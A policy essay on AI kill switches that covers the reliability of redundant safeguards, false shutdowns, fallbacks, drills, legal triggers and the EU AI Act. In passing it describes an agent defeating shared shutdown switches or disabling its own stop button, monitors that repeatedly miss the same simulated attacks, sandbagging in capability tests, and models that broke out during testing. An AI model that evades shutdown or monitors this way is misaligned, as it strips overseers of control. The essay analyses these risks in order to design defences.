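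The second switch is worth having because it makes the protection nine times as reliable, even if 10% of faults are shared between the switches. With no shared faults, it would make the protection 75 times as reliable, and shared faults account for nine-tenths of the remaining risk. A third switch would hardly help. Three switches with no shared faults would fail together about once in 500,000 times, but with 10% shared they fail about once in 1,000. Keeping two switches and halving the shared fraction to 5% gives a failure rate of 1 in 1,600. A legislator with money for only one improvement should therefore make the two switches more different rather than add a third.

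Engineers have tended to underestimate the shared fraction. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations and found that shared faults were more common than reliability calculations usually assumed. It recommended using shared fractions of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, instead of a standard handbook's 5% to 7%. For emergency and process shutdown valves, the closest equipment in the data to a kill switch, it recommended 12% instead of 5%. In the example here, that difference would turn an expected 1 in 1,600 into about 1 in 770. The numbers do not carry over to AI, because the installations varied a lot and valves corrode in ways that software does not. There seems to be no similar field data for AI safeguards, so any reliability figure for a pair of AI kill switches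 relies on a guess at β.

The simple formula also leaves out repair time, which the international safety standard IEC 61508 includes, as Lundteigen and Rausand show in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*. Repairs can add more risk than the hidden faults themselves. In one of their examples, hidden faults make a pair of safeguards fail about one time in 39,000. If the operator disconnects both safeguards for a month whenever one breaks, the added risk is 57 times as large as the risk from hidden faults. If the operator disconnects only the broken one, the added risk is roughly equal to the risk from hidden faults. An AI rule that requires a backup should therefore also require operators to either keep the working switch connected during repairs or stop the system.

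### What AI safeguards are likely to share

Two governors built on the same AI model may add little protection over one, because an instruction that fools one copy will probably fool the other. Companies increasingly use one model to monitor another, and the same problem arises if they run the monitor twice or have it check both the plans and the actions.

Axios reported that Anthropic, in a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitoring caught half of the malicious behavior. If each trial had been an independent coin toss, an attack would have had about one chance in 1,000 of escaping all ten, and probably none of the 40 would have done so. Instead, the monitoring missed 20 attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. Running the same monitor again added very little because it kept missing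 the same attacks. A weaker monitor of a different kind might have added more.

A cloud account can be another shared point of failure. If a company runs its governor and its backup governor under one account, a billing dispute, an expired certificate or one stolen administrator password can disable both, even if they come from different vendors.

The tools for fixing a failure can also depend on the thing that failed. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, protected its internal systems with its own security products, so when its network went down, its engineers risked losing the access they needed to repair it. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* explains that the company audited its essential tools and built backup login routes for 18 key services. An AI developer would have the same problem if its staff used its own model to diagnose faults or operate the shutdown console.

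Petrie's thousands of security blocks would all share one design, so a flaw in the cryptography could unlock every one. He therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block on each chip, some with a different type of cryptography and some with none.

The formula treats faults as accidents. An agent that tries to avoid shutdown is a different kind of common cause, because it could look for whatever the two switches share. If it can reach both, β is effectively 1, and the formula again gives 1 in 100, the same as with one switch. This is a good reason to put the backup at a different point and under someone else's control. Ma and Forzani observe that each type of safeguard depends on its own assumption. Permission limits, for example, depend on people overseeing the agent's actions, while chip licensing depends on the danger coming from unauthorized users. A company that backs up its governor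 with a credential switch at its cloud provider would depend on two assumptions, and an agent would have to defeat both.

### False shutdowns

A second switch can also stop the system by mistake. *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, an engineering textbook, says that when either of two units can stop a process, shutdown is more reliable but false shutdowns are more common. With two such switches, false shutdowns roughly double.

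The usual compromise is two-out-of-three voting, in which the system stops when any two of three units detect a problem. One faulty unit then can't cause a shutdown or prevent one. The table assumes the same switches as before, and that each has one false alarm a year, 10% of false alarms are shared, and repairs are done within a day. The false alarm formulas come from Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*.

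| Arrangement | Fails when needed, no shared faults | Fails when needed, 10% shared | False shutdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One switch | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 a year |
| Two, either can stop | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 900 | about 2 a year |
| Three, any can stop | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 3 a year |
| Three, two must agree | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 750 | about 1 in 9 years |

When redundant switches share faults, requiring a majority vote gives up very little protection compared with letting any one switch trigger a shutdown, and it removes most of the false alarms. Voting also protects better than a single switch and causes fewer false alarms.

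False shutdowns cost money, and Lundteigen and Rausand warn that they also erode confidence in the safety system and make accidents more likely during the restart. Staff who lose time to repeated false alarms will be slower to act on the next one, or will find a way to turn the alarm off. A false activation can itself be dangerous, as when an airbag inflates while someone is driving. Wrongly shutting down an AI system that hospitals or power companies rely on could be dangerous too.

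For AI, voting suits the automatic part of the system better than the human part. Three monitors built on different models could vote on whether to stop the server agent, while an authorized person could always stop it alone. A company could also require more votes for interventions that would do more harm if made by mistake. One alarm might be enough to block deletions for ten minutes, which causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, while two might be needed before the agent loses all its passwords.

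Petrie's chip design has an extreme form of this problem, because any block can halt part of the chip, which makes the whole chip give wrong results. If one block in a million wrongly locked up each year, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have about a 1% chance of failing each year, and a data center with 100,000 chips would have around 1,000 failures a year. The blocks would have to be extremely reliable, or chips would need to tolerate a few that lock by mistake.

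### Safe states and fallbacks

A governor can crash like any other program, so its designers must choose whether it fails open, letting commands through unchecked, or fails closed, stopping the agent from doing anything. Cloudflare reviewed its critical services with this choice in mind after two outages in late 2025. Those services now keep using the last settings that worked when they can, and engineers have decided case by case whether the others should run with reduced protection or stop. Cloudflare chose to have its bot detector fail open, since letting some bots through does less harm than taking customers' websites offline.

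If the governor crashes, the server agent could keep reading temperatures and error logs, because reading does little damage, but it should lose the ability to delete data or install software. The company can also arrange the work so that stopping is safe at almost any moment. If the agent updates ten machines at a time and finishes each group before starting another, a sudden stop leaves at most ten machines half-updated instead of a hundred.

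After the switch shuts off an agent, something else has to do its work. One option is an older, weaker model that the company already trusts. This model needs its own passwords, because the switch has canceled the agent's, and it must run on servers that the switch has not turned off. Falling back to it works if the problem lies in the newer model. It does not help much if the problem came from outside, such as malicious instructions hidden in an error log, because the older model will read the same log and may be easier to trick. For the most urgent tasks, a plain script that restarts failed machines may be a better substitute, because it does not follow instructions hidden in text.

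### Drills

In the formula, the time between tests matters as much as the fault rate. Suppose the switches in the example were tested every six months. Testing them monthly instead would cut the pair's failure rate from 1 in 900 to about 1 in 5,900, even with 10% of faults shared. Adding a third switch would help far less and probably cost more. But a test finds only the faults it triggers, so a company that always tests the easy case learns little about the others.

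A kill switch can itself cause an outage, as happened at Cloudflare on December 5, 2025. The company had successfully used its switch several times to disable faulty firewall rules. That day, its engineers followed the written procedure and used the switch on a type of rule they had never disabled before. This triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. Customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic experienced failures, and service took about 25 minutes to recover, according to Cloudflare (2025). Kill switches are meant to act quickly, but because the change reached the whole network within about a minute, no one could catch the error while it affected only a few customers.

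The company has since held drills with small teams. On April 7, 2026, more than 200 staff took part in a larger one to practice using the backup login routes under pressure.

In *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, the campaign group ControlAI proposes a similar drill for the whole AI industry. All advanced AI services would shut down for five minutes every six months, and companies that did not comply would face penalties. ControlAI compares this to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which operators test every hour. The drill would show whether companies can stop their models and reveal undocumented dependencies, such as a pharmacy whose ordering system fails without a chatbot. Five minutes might be too short to show whether fallback systems can carry the load for a day. Because the software changes every week, developers would also need smaller tests between drills, perhaps after each major update.

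## What should trigger the duty: compute, tested capability, revenue, use or an incident?

A law that requires a kill switch needs a trigger early enough for the switch to be in place before anyone needs it. Legislators can base the trigger on the computing power used to train a model, the model's test results, its developer's revenue, how people use it, or harm it has already caused. Computing power is the earliest of these signals but only a rough guide to danger, and actual harm is the surest but comes last.

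*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, compares possible triggers by how early anyone can know their values, how easy they are to measure, and whether outsiders can check them. The table applies the first and last tests to the five triggers and adds the easiest way around each.

| Trigger | First known | Can outsiders check it? | Easiest way around it |
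|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Before training, from the developer's plan | Yes, if the cloud provider cooperates | Add the ability after training, or copy it from a larger model |
| Tested capability | Once a model exists to test | Yes, by repeating the tests | Test halfheartedly |
| Revenue | When the year's accounts close | Yes, from audited accounts | Give the model away or keep it in-house |
| Use | At deployment or later | Partly, but rarely for downloaded models | Describe the use as something else |
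| Incident | After the harm or near miss | Only if somebody noticed it | Don't look, or don't report |

### Compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for using compute as the trigger. It starts from scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction errors shrink along a fairly smooth curve as developers use more computation in training. Models with fewer errors tend to do better at practical tasks, and more capable models can do more damage. Because each of these links is only a tendency, Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

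They still preferred training compute as a first filter, because regulators can get the figure early. Large training runs are expensive, so developers estimate the compute in advance. A cloud provider can confirm the amount without seeing the training data or the model's design. Compute is also hard to fake. A developer can lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much weaker, but with a given training method it cannot use less compute and keep the same ability.

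Heim and Koessler concluded that cruder measures should trigger cheaper, more provisional duties. Passing a FLOP threshold should lead to notification and testing, and the test results should determine which safeguards the developer must keep. Under the three-band rule, a FLOP count might justify a temporary kill switch, which the developer could remove if tests found nothing dangerous.

Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute thresholds were likely to fail. She pointed to small models that beat much larger ones, such as Aya 23, which has 8 billion weights and easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Better data and training methods had made up for its smaller size. She also noted that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and that the rules left gaps in how to count FLOP that developers could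 exploit.

Her comparisons are weaker evidence than they look because she counted weights, not FLOP. Training a language model takes roughly six FLOP per weight for each token, or piece of a word, that the model reads. A model with 8 billion weights that reads 15 trillion tokens therefore uses about 7×10^23 FLOP, more than a model with 176 billion weights that reads 400 billion tokens. She also compared models from different years, BLOOM from 2022 and Aya 23 from 2024, so the comparison mostly shows that training methods improved, which Heim and Koessler accepted.

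Both sides agreed that a fixed compute threshold goes out of date, but they disagreed about how fast. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, and they doubted that improvements after the main training run would let a model catch up with one trained on many times more compute. Later evidence favors Hooker on this point, though not on every point in the dispute.

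### Ability that the training count misses

Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that improvements increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training, although larger initial runs still help. This later work includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Heim and Koessler recommended leaving later work out of the compute count, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as the main run and, with one small exception, never more than about 14%. That reason weakens as developers move more of their compute to the later stage.

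Regulators can count the compute used in both initial and later training. Under the EU's law, developers must include fine-tuning in the total. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposals for international AI agreements, lists one that would cap total training compute at 10^24 FLOP and later training at 10^23 FLOP.

Compute is harder to count when a developer uses distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher" model. The law firm Fenwick, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, notes that the student could be nearly as capable as its teacher while using less than 10^25 FLOP, though the EU could still catch it under the law's other criteria, such as benchmarks. Counting the compute used to produce the teacher's answers would help a little, but training the teacher usually takes more compute, and the student's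 developer might not have done that training.

The biggest gap in a training-compute threshold is inference. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model trained below the threshold could become as powerful as one above it if its users apply enough computing power to each answer. Current techniques stop helping at some point, so someone who gave a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, 100,000 times its usual computing power would probably waste most of it.

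A statute could add inference to the compute count, but then the same weights would be above the line for one customer and below it for another, and the developer would not know which until the customer started work. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that existing compute thresholds ignore inference, and it recommends keeping them only to pick out models for a closer look. The research group Epoch AI reports in its *Data Insights* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

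Developers can also hide training runs. *The Closing Window* (2026) says a training threshold works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the line stay harmless. Distributed training, which spreads one run over many small clusters, undermines the first condition. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for the data traffic these runs produce, or having intelligence agencies search for them. For now, developers may not need distributed training to hide a run, since Ansari found that regulators in the jurisdictions he reviewed rely on companies' own compute figures and have no independent technical means of checking them.

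Compute is still a reasonable way to choose which models to test, because among models of the same generation, those that used the most compute are mostly the ones to worry about. But compute below the threshold is no longer good evidence that a system is safe.

### How many models a fixed line would cover

A fixed compute threshold also covers more models each year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected how much computing power developers would have and how they would divide it among models of different sizes. In April 2025 there were about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. By the end of 2028 they expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with a median of 81.

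Epoch AI used a different method in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) and projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its pessimistic scenario for AI investment and about 80 in its optimistic one. Its median projection was 235 by 2030.

Both forecasts probably undercount the systems a kill switch law would have to deal with. Epoch AI counts a model and its retrained versions as one, and it leaves out models that companies never reveal. Grouping versions together may not matter much for the regulator's workload, since one switch at the developer can serve every version it hosts. The hidden models matter more, because a developer's strongest system may be one it uses only internally.

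A relative threshold would keep the number of covered models manageable. If the law covered only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, Kumar and Manning expect it to catch 14 to 16 new models a year. Hooker likewise proposed a threshold that moves automatically with each year's models, along with an index of several measures instead of FLOP alone. A moving threshold suits a law meant to monitor the newest models, but works poorly for a kill switch law because a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would no longer be covered once someone trained another with more than 10^27, although it would be just as dangerous as before and probably in wider use.

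### How far below the cutoff the trigger should be

Suppose a law uses compute as a proxy for capability and forbids training runs above 10^27 FLOP, as two of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* would. The trigger for the duty to install safeguards has to be low enough that a developer who crosses it can install them before reaching the limit.

The necessary distance depends on growth and on error. Heim and Koessler put the growth in training compute at about fourfold a year. If the safeguards take six months to build and test, a developer's largest run doubles in the meantime, since 4 to the power of one-half is 2. If the reported count may be wrong by a factor of four, the true figure could be four times as high. The margin is 2 × 4 = 8, and the trigger falls at 1.25×10^26 FLOP:

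trigger = cutoff ÷ (yearly growth^(years to install) × measurement error)

If installation took a year, the trigger would drop to about 6×10^25. If regulators halved the measurement error, it would rise to 2.5×10^26. Installing the safeguards overnight would help developers as much by raising the trigger to the same level, but better measurement is probably easier to achieve.

The calculation leaves out improvements made after training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute, and suggest that regulators could add a safety buffer of about ten. That would lower the trigger to 1.25×10^25. The two proposals with a 10^27 ban start regulating close to that level, at 10^25. With the same fourfold error, their hundredfold gap between trigger and ban leaves more than two years for installation. A lower trigger also covers more models that are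 harmless. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, moving a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would double the number of models above it by the end of 2028.

This also assumes that training runs grow smoothly, but a company can jump from a small run to one that crosses both lines. A cluster of a million chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second and doing useful work 40% of the time, would get from 1.25×10^26 to 10^27 FLOP in about 25 days. That is too little time to build a governor or kill switch, so the duty would have to begin when the developer plans the run.

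A limit on cluster speed would also help. One of the two proposals bans clusters faster than 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 such chips, as well as runs above 10^27 FLOP. At that speed, the same stretch would take more than eight months. The other proposal's limit is 10^19 FLOP per second, at which it would take almost seven years. These delays disappear if a developer can train one model across several permitted clusters.

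### Compute priced in dollars

Some bills set the compute threshold in dollars, such as the AI Kill Switch Act, which sets it at $100 million. The equivalent in FLOP is the budget divided by the price of a chip-hour, multiplied by 3,600 seconds, the chip's peak speed in FLOP per second and the share of that speed that training uses.

A threshold set in dollars should slowly loosen as computation gets cheaper. At $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours. If each chip runs at 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and 40% of that capacity is used, the total is about 7×10^25 FLOP. If the hourly price halved, a developer could double its training run without exceeding a $100 million threshold. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every two years.

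A $100 million threshold tightened in 2026 because chip rental prices rose. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives the price of completed rentals in mid-October, at which $100 million buys about 5.3×10^25 FLOP. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, citing figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, put the rise since January at 35% for the H100 and 160% for the newer H200, so the same money buys less than two-fifths as much time on an H200. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $70 million, using an optimistic $1.80 an hour. At October's price, with their other assumptions unchanged, it would cost about $107 million. A model that would have been exempt under their assumptions would now be covered, although it would be no more dangerous.

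The law would also have to specify which price counts. In the same week of October, the median advertised rate for an H100 was $3.53. A run that cost $120 million at advertised rates would cost about $93 million at the rates customers paid, and a developer near the threshold would choose the lower figure. Prices can also move in opposite directions at once. According to tradingcenter.it's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis*, the research firm SemiAnalysis saw rental contract prices for some newer chips fall 10% in November, while Elon Musk reported rising prices for the large, well-connected clusters that frontier training needs.

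Legislators could tie the threshold to a published price index. S&P Global Energy has begun publishing daily price assessments for four Nvidia chips, but they cover publicly available cloud services. A developer that owns its chips or rents 50,000 of them on a private contract has different costs.

A law meant to reduce danger should set its threshold in FLOP rather than dollars, because cheaper chips do not make a model trained with a given amount of compute any safer. The argument for a dollar threshold is that it follows what a company can afford. As chips get cheaper, it continues to exclude small developers, while a FLOP threshold gradually covers them. If legislators want to spare small firms, they should do so separately.

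### Tested capability

To turn a capability test into a legal threshold, regulators start from a harm, such as a break-in at a power company, and choose tasks that someone would need to complete to cause it. Then they decide how many of those tasks a model must complete to cross the threshold. Outsiders can repeat these tests more easily than they can repeat a private training run.

The law must also say who bears the burden of proof. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A statute that applied only to models proven to have that ability might have exempted all of them. If it applied to any model whose developer could not rule the ability out, it would cover them, along with some harmless models that are hard to test.

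Tests can understate a model's ability even when the model isn't hiding anything. If a model succeeds at a break-in on 2% of its attempts, a tester who tries ten times has an 18% chance of seeing a success, while an attacker who tries 200 times has a 98% chance. Testers may also use worse tools than the eventual users, and the tools improve after the tests are over. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend that testers enhance a model as much as they can before measuring it, and that they test again periodically. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, can lower the results further. A developer can also lower them by giving its testers little time.

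A warning level below the critical one allows for some of these errors. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie stronger security and deployment controls to capability thresholds. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from 2024, set alert thresholds below what it called critical capability levels, to warn when a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. The company aimed to test again after every sixfold increase in effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms, and after every three months of fine-tuning.

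This is like the margin below 10^27 FLOP, but it is harder to calculate because hacking ability can't be divided into fractions as compute can. The warning has to be an easier task of the same kind. If the cutoff is breaking into a well-defended network without human help, the warning might be breaking into a poorly defended one, or finishing half of the steps. No one will know how many months separate the two until a model has done both. Heim and Koessler add that abilities sometimes jump, or appear to because a test without partial credit records no progress until the model gets everything right.

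Capability tests can also trigger the duty too late, because they need a model to test. By then a thief could copy the weights, or employees could already be using the model. And testers look only for dangers they have thought of. For that reason *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would keep compute as the main trigger and use test results to adjust the threshold.

### Revenue

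The AI Kill Switch Act and the Illinois law also use a $500 million revenue threshold. Revenue is easy to verify, because accountants already audit it, and it shows whether a company can afford the safeguards. But a company's revenue is weak evidence about any particular model.

Bommasani and colleagues advise against general company-size thresholds in AI. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is small but built an influential and potentially risky model, while a threshold based on total size would cover a large retailer that is only trying out AI. The Kill Switch Act counts only AI revenue, which excludes the retailer but still misses a company like DeepSeek if it earns little.

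A revenue trigger can also take effect too late. Suppose a new company begins selling a powerful agent in January 2027 and its revenue passes $500 million that autumn. If the law counts the previous calendar year's revenue, the duty begins in January 2028. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, models with downloadable weights trail the best closed ones by six to seven months. If that gap holds, anyone could download an agent with similar hacking skills months before the company had to install a kill switch.

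A company could stay below a revenue threshold by giving its model away, or by bundling it with another product and assigning the income to that product. A laboratory that has not sold anything yet would also be exempt. Some companies may decide that they are not covered. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York rule on AI that left companies to judge for themselves whether it applied to them, and most reported nothing.

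Revenue would be a better basis for deciding how much a company must spend on audits and backups than for deciding whether it needs a switch. The best argument for a revenue trigger is that it protects startups and university laboratories, but a compute threshold already protects most of them, since hardly any can spend $100 million on one training run. The additional companies that a revenue test would exempt are mostly those with plenty of computing power and few customers. They may have small safety teams, and they have the least practice in shutting systems down.

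### Use

A use trigger can count users or look at what the system does. Counting users shows how many people a failure would affect. The EU's rules for online platforms, for example, add duties at 45 million monthly users. But a widely used system is also more disruptive to stop, so a high count is perhaps a better reason to require a fallback for customers than to require a kill switch.

A system's actions are more relevant to governors. The server agent would be dangerous even with a modest model because it holds passwords. A law could require a governor for any agent that can delete data, move money or install software without a person's approval, whatever its FLOP count. European trading law already uses this kind of trigger. The operator hands out the passwords, so it would know on the first day whether the law applied.

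This would close a gap in thresholds for developers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that existing thresholds specify what developers should do as their models improve but include little about who may obtain those models' abilities.

Companies could avoid a trigger based on use by describing their systems differently. An agent that drafts commands for a clerk to approve would be exempt, even if the clerk approves 400 an hour without reading them. Regulators would need a test for real oversight, and they might have to inspect thousands of companies instead of a dozen developers. Bommasani and colleagues note that when users download a model, its developer may not know how many users it has or what they do with it.

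A trigger based on public deployment would have missed the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the law would also have to count internal use and testing.

### Incidents

An incident trigger starts the duty after something goes wrong. It doesn't require predicting what a model might do, and it can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments collect reports of such events, as they already do for aircraft and vaccines. They propose starting with a short list of harms that developers must report, while letting users report voluntarily.

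An incident comes too late to be the only trigger for a kill switch, because the company would be building the switch during the emergency. This trigger could also encourage companies to hide incidents. Even mandatory reporting systems suffer from underreporting, and Bommasani and colleagues cite adverse reactions to vaccines as an example. If reporting an incident brought an expensive duty, a company would have a further reason to stay quiet, or to monitor its systems less closely so that it had nothing to report.

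Lawmakers could weaken the incentive not to report incidents by separating the report from the duty. In American aviation, NASA runs a confidential reporting system and a different agency enforces the rules. The duty could also apply to every similar system at once, as the NRC's requirements did after the incidents at Browns Ferry and Salem. Under such an AI law, an agent's escape from a test might lower the compute trigger for everyone or move a whole type of agent into the restricted band. A company that reported an incident would still lose something, but so would its competitors.

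### Joining triggers with "and" or "or"

Most proposals use more than one trigger, and the effect depends on whether the law requires all of them or any one. The AI Kill Switch Act and the Illinois law cover a developer only if it meets both the size and revenue thresholds. Suppose each of two triggers misses one in five dangerous systems, for unrelated reasons. A law that requires both triggers would miss 36% of dangerous systems, because escaping either one is enough to avoid the duty. A law that requires only one of the two would miss 4%.

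Joining two triggers with "or" puts more harmless systems in the restricted band than joining them with "and". If each trigger independently catches 10% of harmless systems by mistake, "or" catches 19% and "and" only 1%. Legislators worried about burdens on business will prefer "and". "Or" makes more sense for a light duty, such as telling the regulator about a planned training run, and the law could use "and" for more burdensome duties.

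Two triggers, like backup switches, help less if they fail for the same reason. The FLOP count and pre-release tests both miss a system that gains its ability after release, from better tools or more computing power per answer. A rule based on the passwords an agent holds would still cover it.

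## Which AI laws in force use thresholds, and do any require a kill switch?

Several AI laws now use compute thresholds, but none of the rules that use them appears to require a kill switch. The European Union, California, New York, Illinois and South Korea require developers of the largest models to assess risks and report incidents. One of these laws, the EU's 2024 AI Act, separately requires a stop mechanism for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, but that duty does not begin until December 2027.

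### The European stop button

The AI Act puts heavy duties on systems it classifies as "high-risk" based on their purpose. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk uses in Annex III include recruitment, credit scoring, insurance pricing, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A second group is AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

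Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own names, to design them so that people can oversee them. These people must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The Act leaves each provider to work out what a safe state is. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the current wording of the article.

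This duty is weaker than a requirement for an external kill switch. It applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 does not require the button to be beyond the system's reach, so a button on the program's own screen could be enough. That is adequate for software that ranks job applicants, but not for the server agent, which could disable the button. Article 15 requires protection against unauthorized outsiders who try to alter a system, but does not mention a system that alters its own safeguards.

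The button is also for the customer's staff, and the Act does not expressly require the provider to be able to stop the system remotely. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and that would often be difficult without some remote control.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may use redundancy to achieve this, including backup or fail-safe plans, but it is optional. The aim is to keep the system working, so a provider could add redundancy to its hiring software without adding a second stop button.

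None of this applies yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products now start on August 2, 2028. The Omnibus attributes the delay to technical standards and national enforcement authorities not being ready in time. The Legal 500 notes that the new dates will apply whether or not the standards are ready.

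Older systems may be exempt. The rules cover a system already on the market before the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. For example, a company that sells hiring software in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might never have to add a stop button.

The Omnibus also moved machinery to the list of products regulated mainly by their own sector's legislation. The Machinery Regulation will therefore require an emergency stop on a factory robot with AI, probably before the AI Act requires one for hiring software.

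### A narrow governor duty that already applies

One part of the AI Act comes close to requiring a governor. Since December 2, 2026, it has banned AI systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also bans general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent them.

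The introduction to the European Union's Omnibus gives examples of suitable safeguards. Some act during training, such as cleaning the data. Others are software governors that act while the system runs, including filters on prompts and images, restrictions on use, and tools that detect abuse. The introduction also says that the ban should not prevent providers from developing the technical ability to generate images.

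For this one ability, the Act has the same structure as the three-band rule. It adds no duty for a generator that cannot make such images, requires safeguards for one that can, and bans one intended to make them. Breaking the Act's bans can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The approach would be harder to extend to loss of control. An inspector can test an image generator by typing prompts and checking the output, but there is no equally simple test for whether an agent will later evade its operators. The ban also does not require a kill switch, although a provider that learns of misuse must take reasonable corrective measures.

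### Europe's compute threshold

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Article 51 classifies one of these models as having "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities when its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

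The legal test is therefore capability, and compute is a proxy that a developer can challenge. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the test or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also change the compute threshold as technology improves, without a new act of the European Parliament, which answers part of Hooker's objection to fixed thresholds.

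Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the hardware against intruders. It does not require developers to be able to stop a model. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Omnibus did not delay these duties. They have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2, 2026.

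The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying, according to Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act.

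The Code's chapter on safety and security covers only models with systemic risk, and it requires developers to always assess four risks, including loss of control. Signatories define risk tiers, based largely on what a model can do, and decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. If a model's risks are not acceptable, signatories must take measures that can include withholding, restricting or recalling it. This resembles a capability cutoff, except that each company sets its own. The Code lists input and output filters and gradual release among possible safeguards, but it does not appear to commit signatories to any particular way of shutting a model down.

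The Code may still be the quickest route to a European kill switch for large models. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must encourage reviews of the Code where appropriate. A revised Code could ask for an external kill switch as a way to meet the existing duty to reduce systemic risk. Companies could offer the Commission an alternative, but would have to explain why it was adequate.

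### Why the stop duty and the threshold need not meet

The duty to include a stop mechanism depends on how a system is used, not on whether its model exceeds the compute threshold. From December 2027, new versions of a program that ranks job applicants need a stop mechanism, even if a small company trained the program with 10^20 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP that writes software for millions of customers does not need one.

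Both rules can apply to the same model, but they impose separate duties. If a supplier builds its hiring product on the large model, the supplier must provide the stop mechanism, and the model's developer must do the testing and incident reporting. When a recruiter uses the stop mechanism, the ranking of applicants stops, but the model keeps running for everyone else. A company that adapts a general chatbot to rank applicants can itself become the provider and have to supply the stop mechanism.

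Probably neither duty would apply to the server agent. Running an ordinary company's servers is not on the high-risk list, and the developer's duties under the threshold cover only the model. AI used in critical infrastructure is on the list only if it serves as a safety component. The Omnibus narrowed that term to components intended to protect people or property, which excludes AI meant solely for automation, service efficiency or better performance.

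A water company could therefore buy an agent to automate its servers and have no duty to ensure it can be stopped, even if a bad command from the agent could halt the pumps. The provider's own description of the agent's intended purpose determines whether the duty applies.

Article 14 mainly protects people whom an AI system judges, such as applicants, borrowers and students. A stop button at the employer or bank is the right tool when such a system makes bad decisions. The drafters were not trying to contain an agent that breaks into other companies' computers. To address that danger, the law would have to attach the duty to either the model or the agent's permissions.

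### The Commission's power to restrict or recall a model

After a model's release, the Commission may use Article 93 of the AI Act to request that its developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that ignores such a request up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

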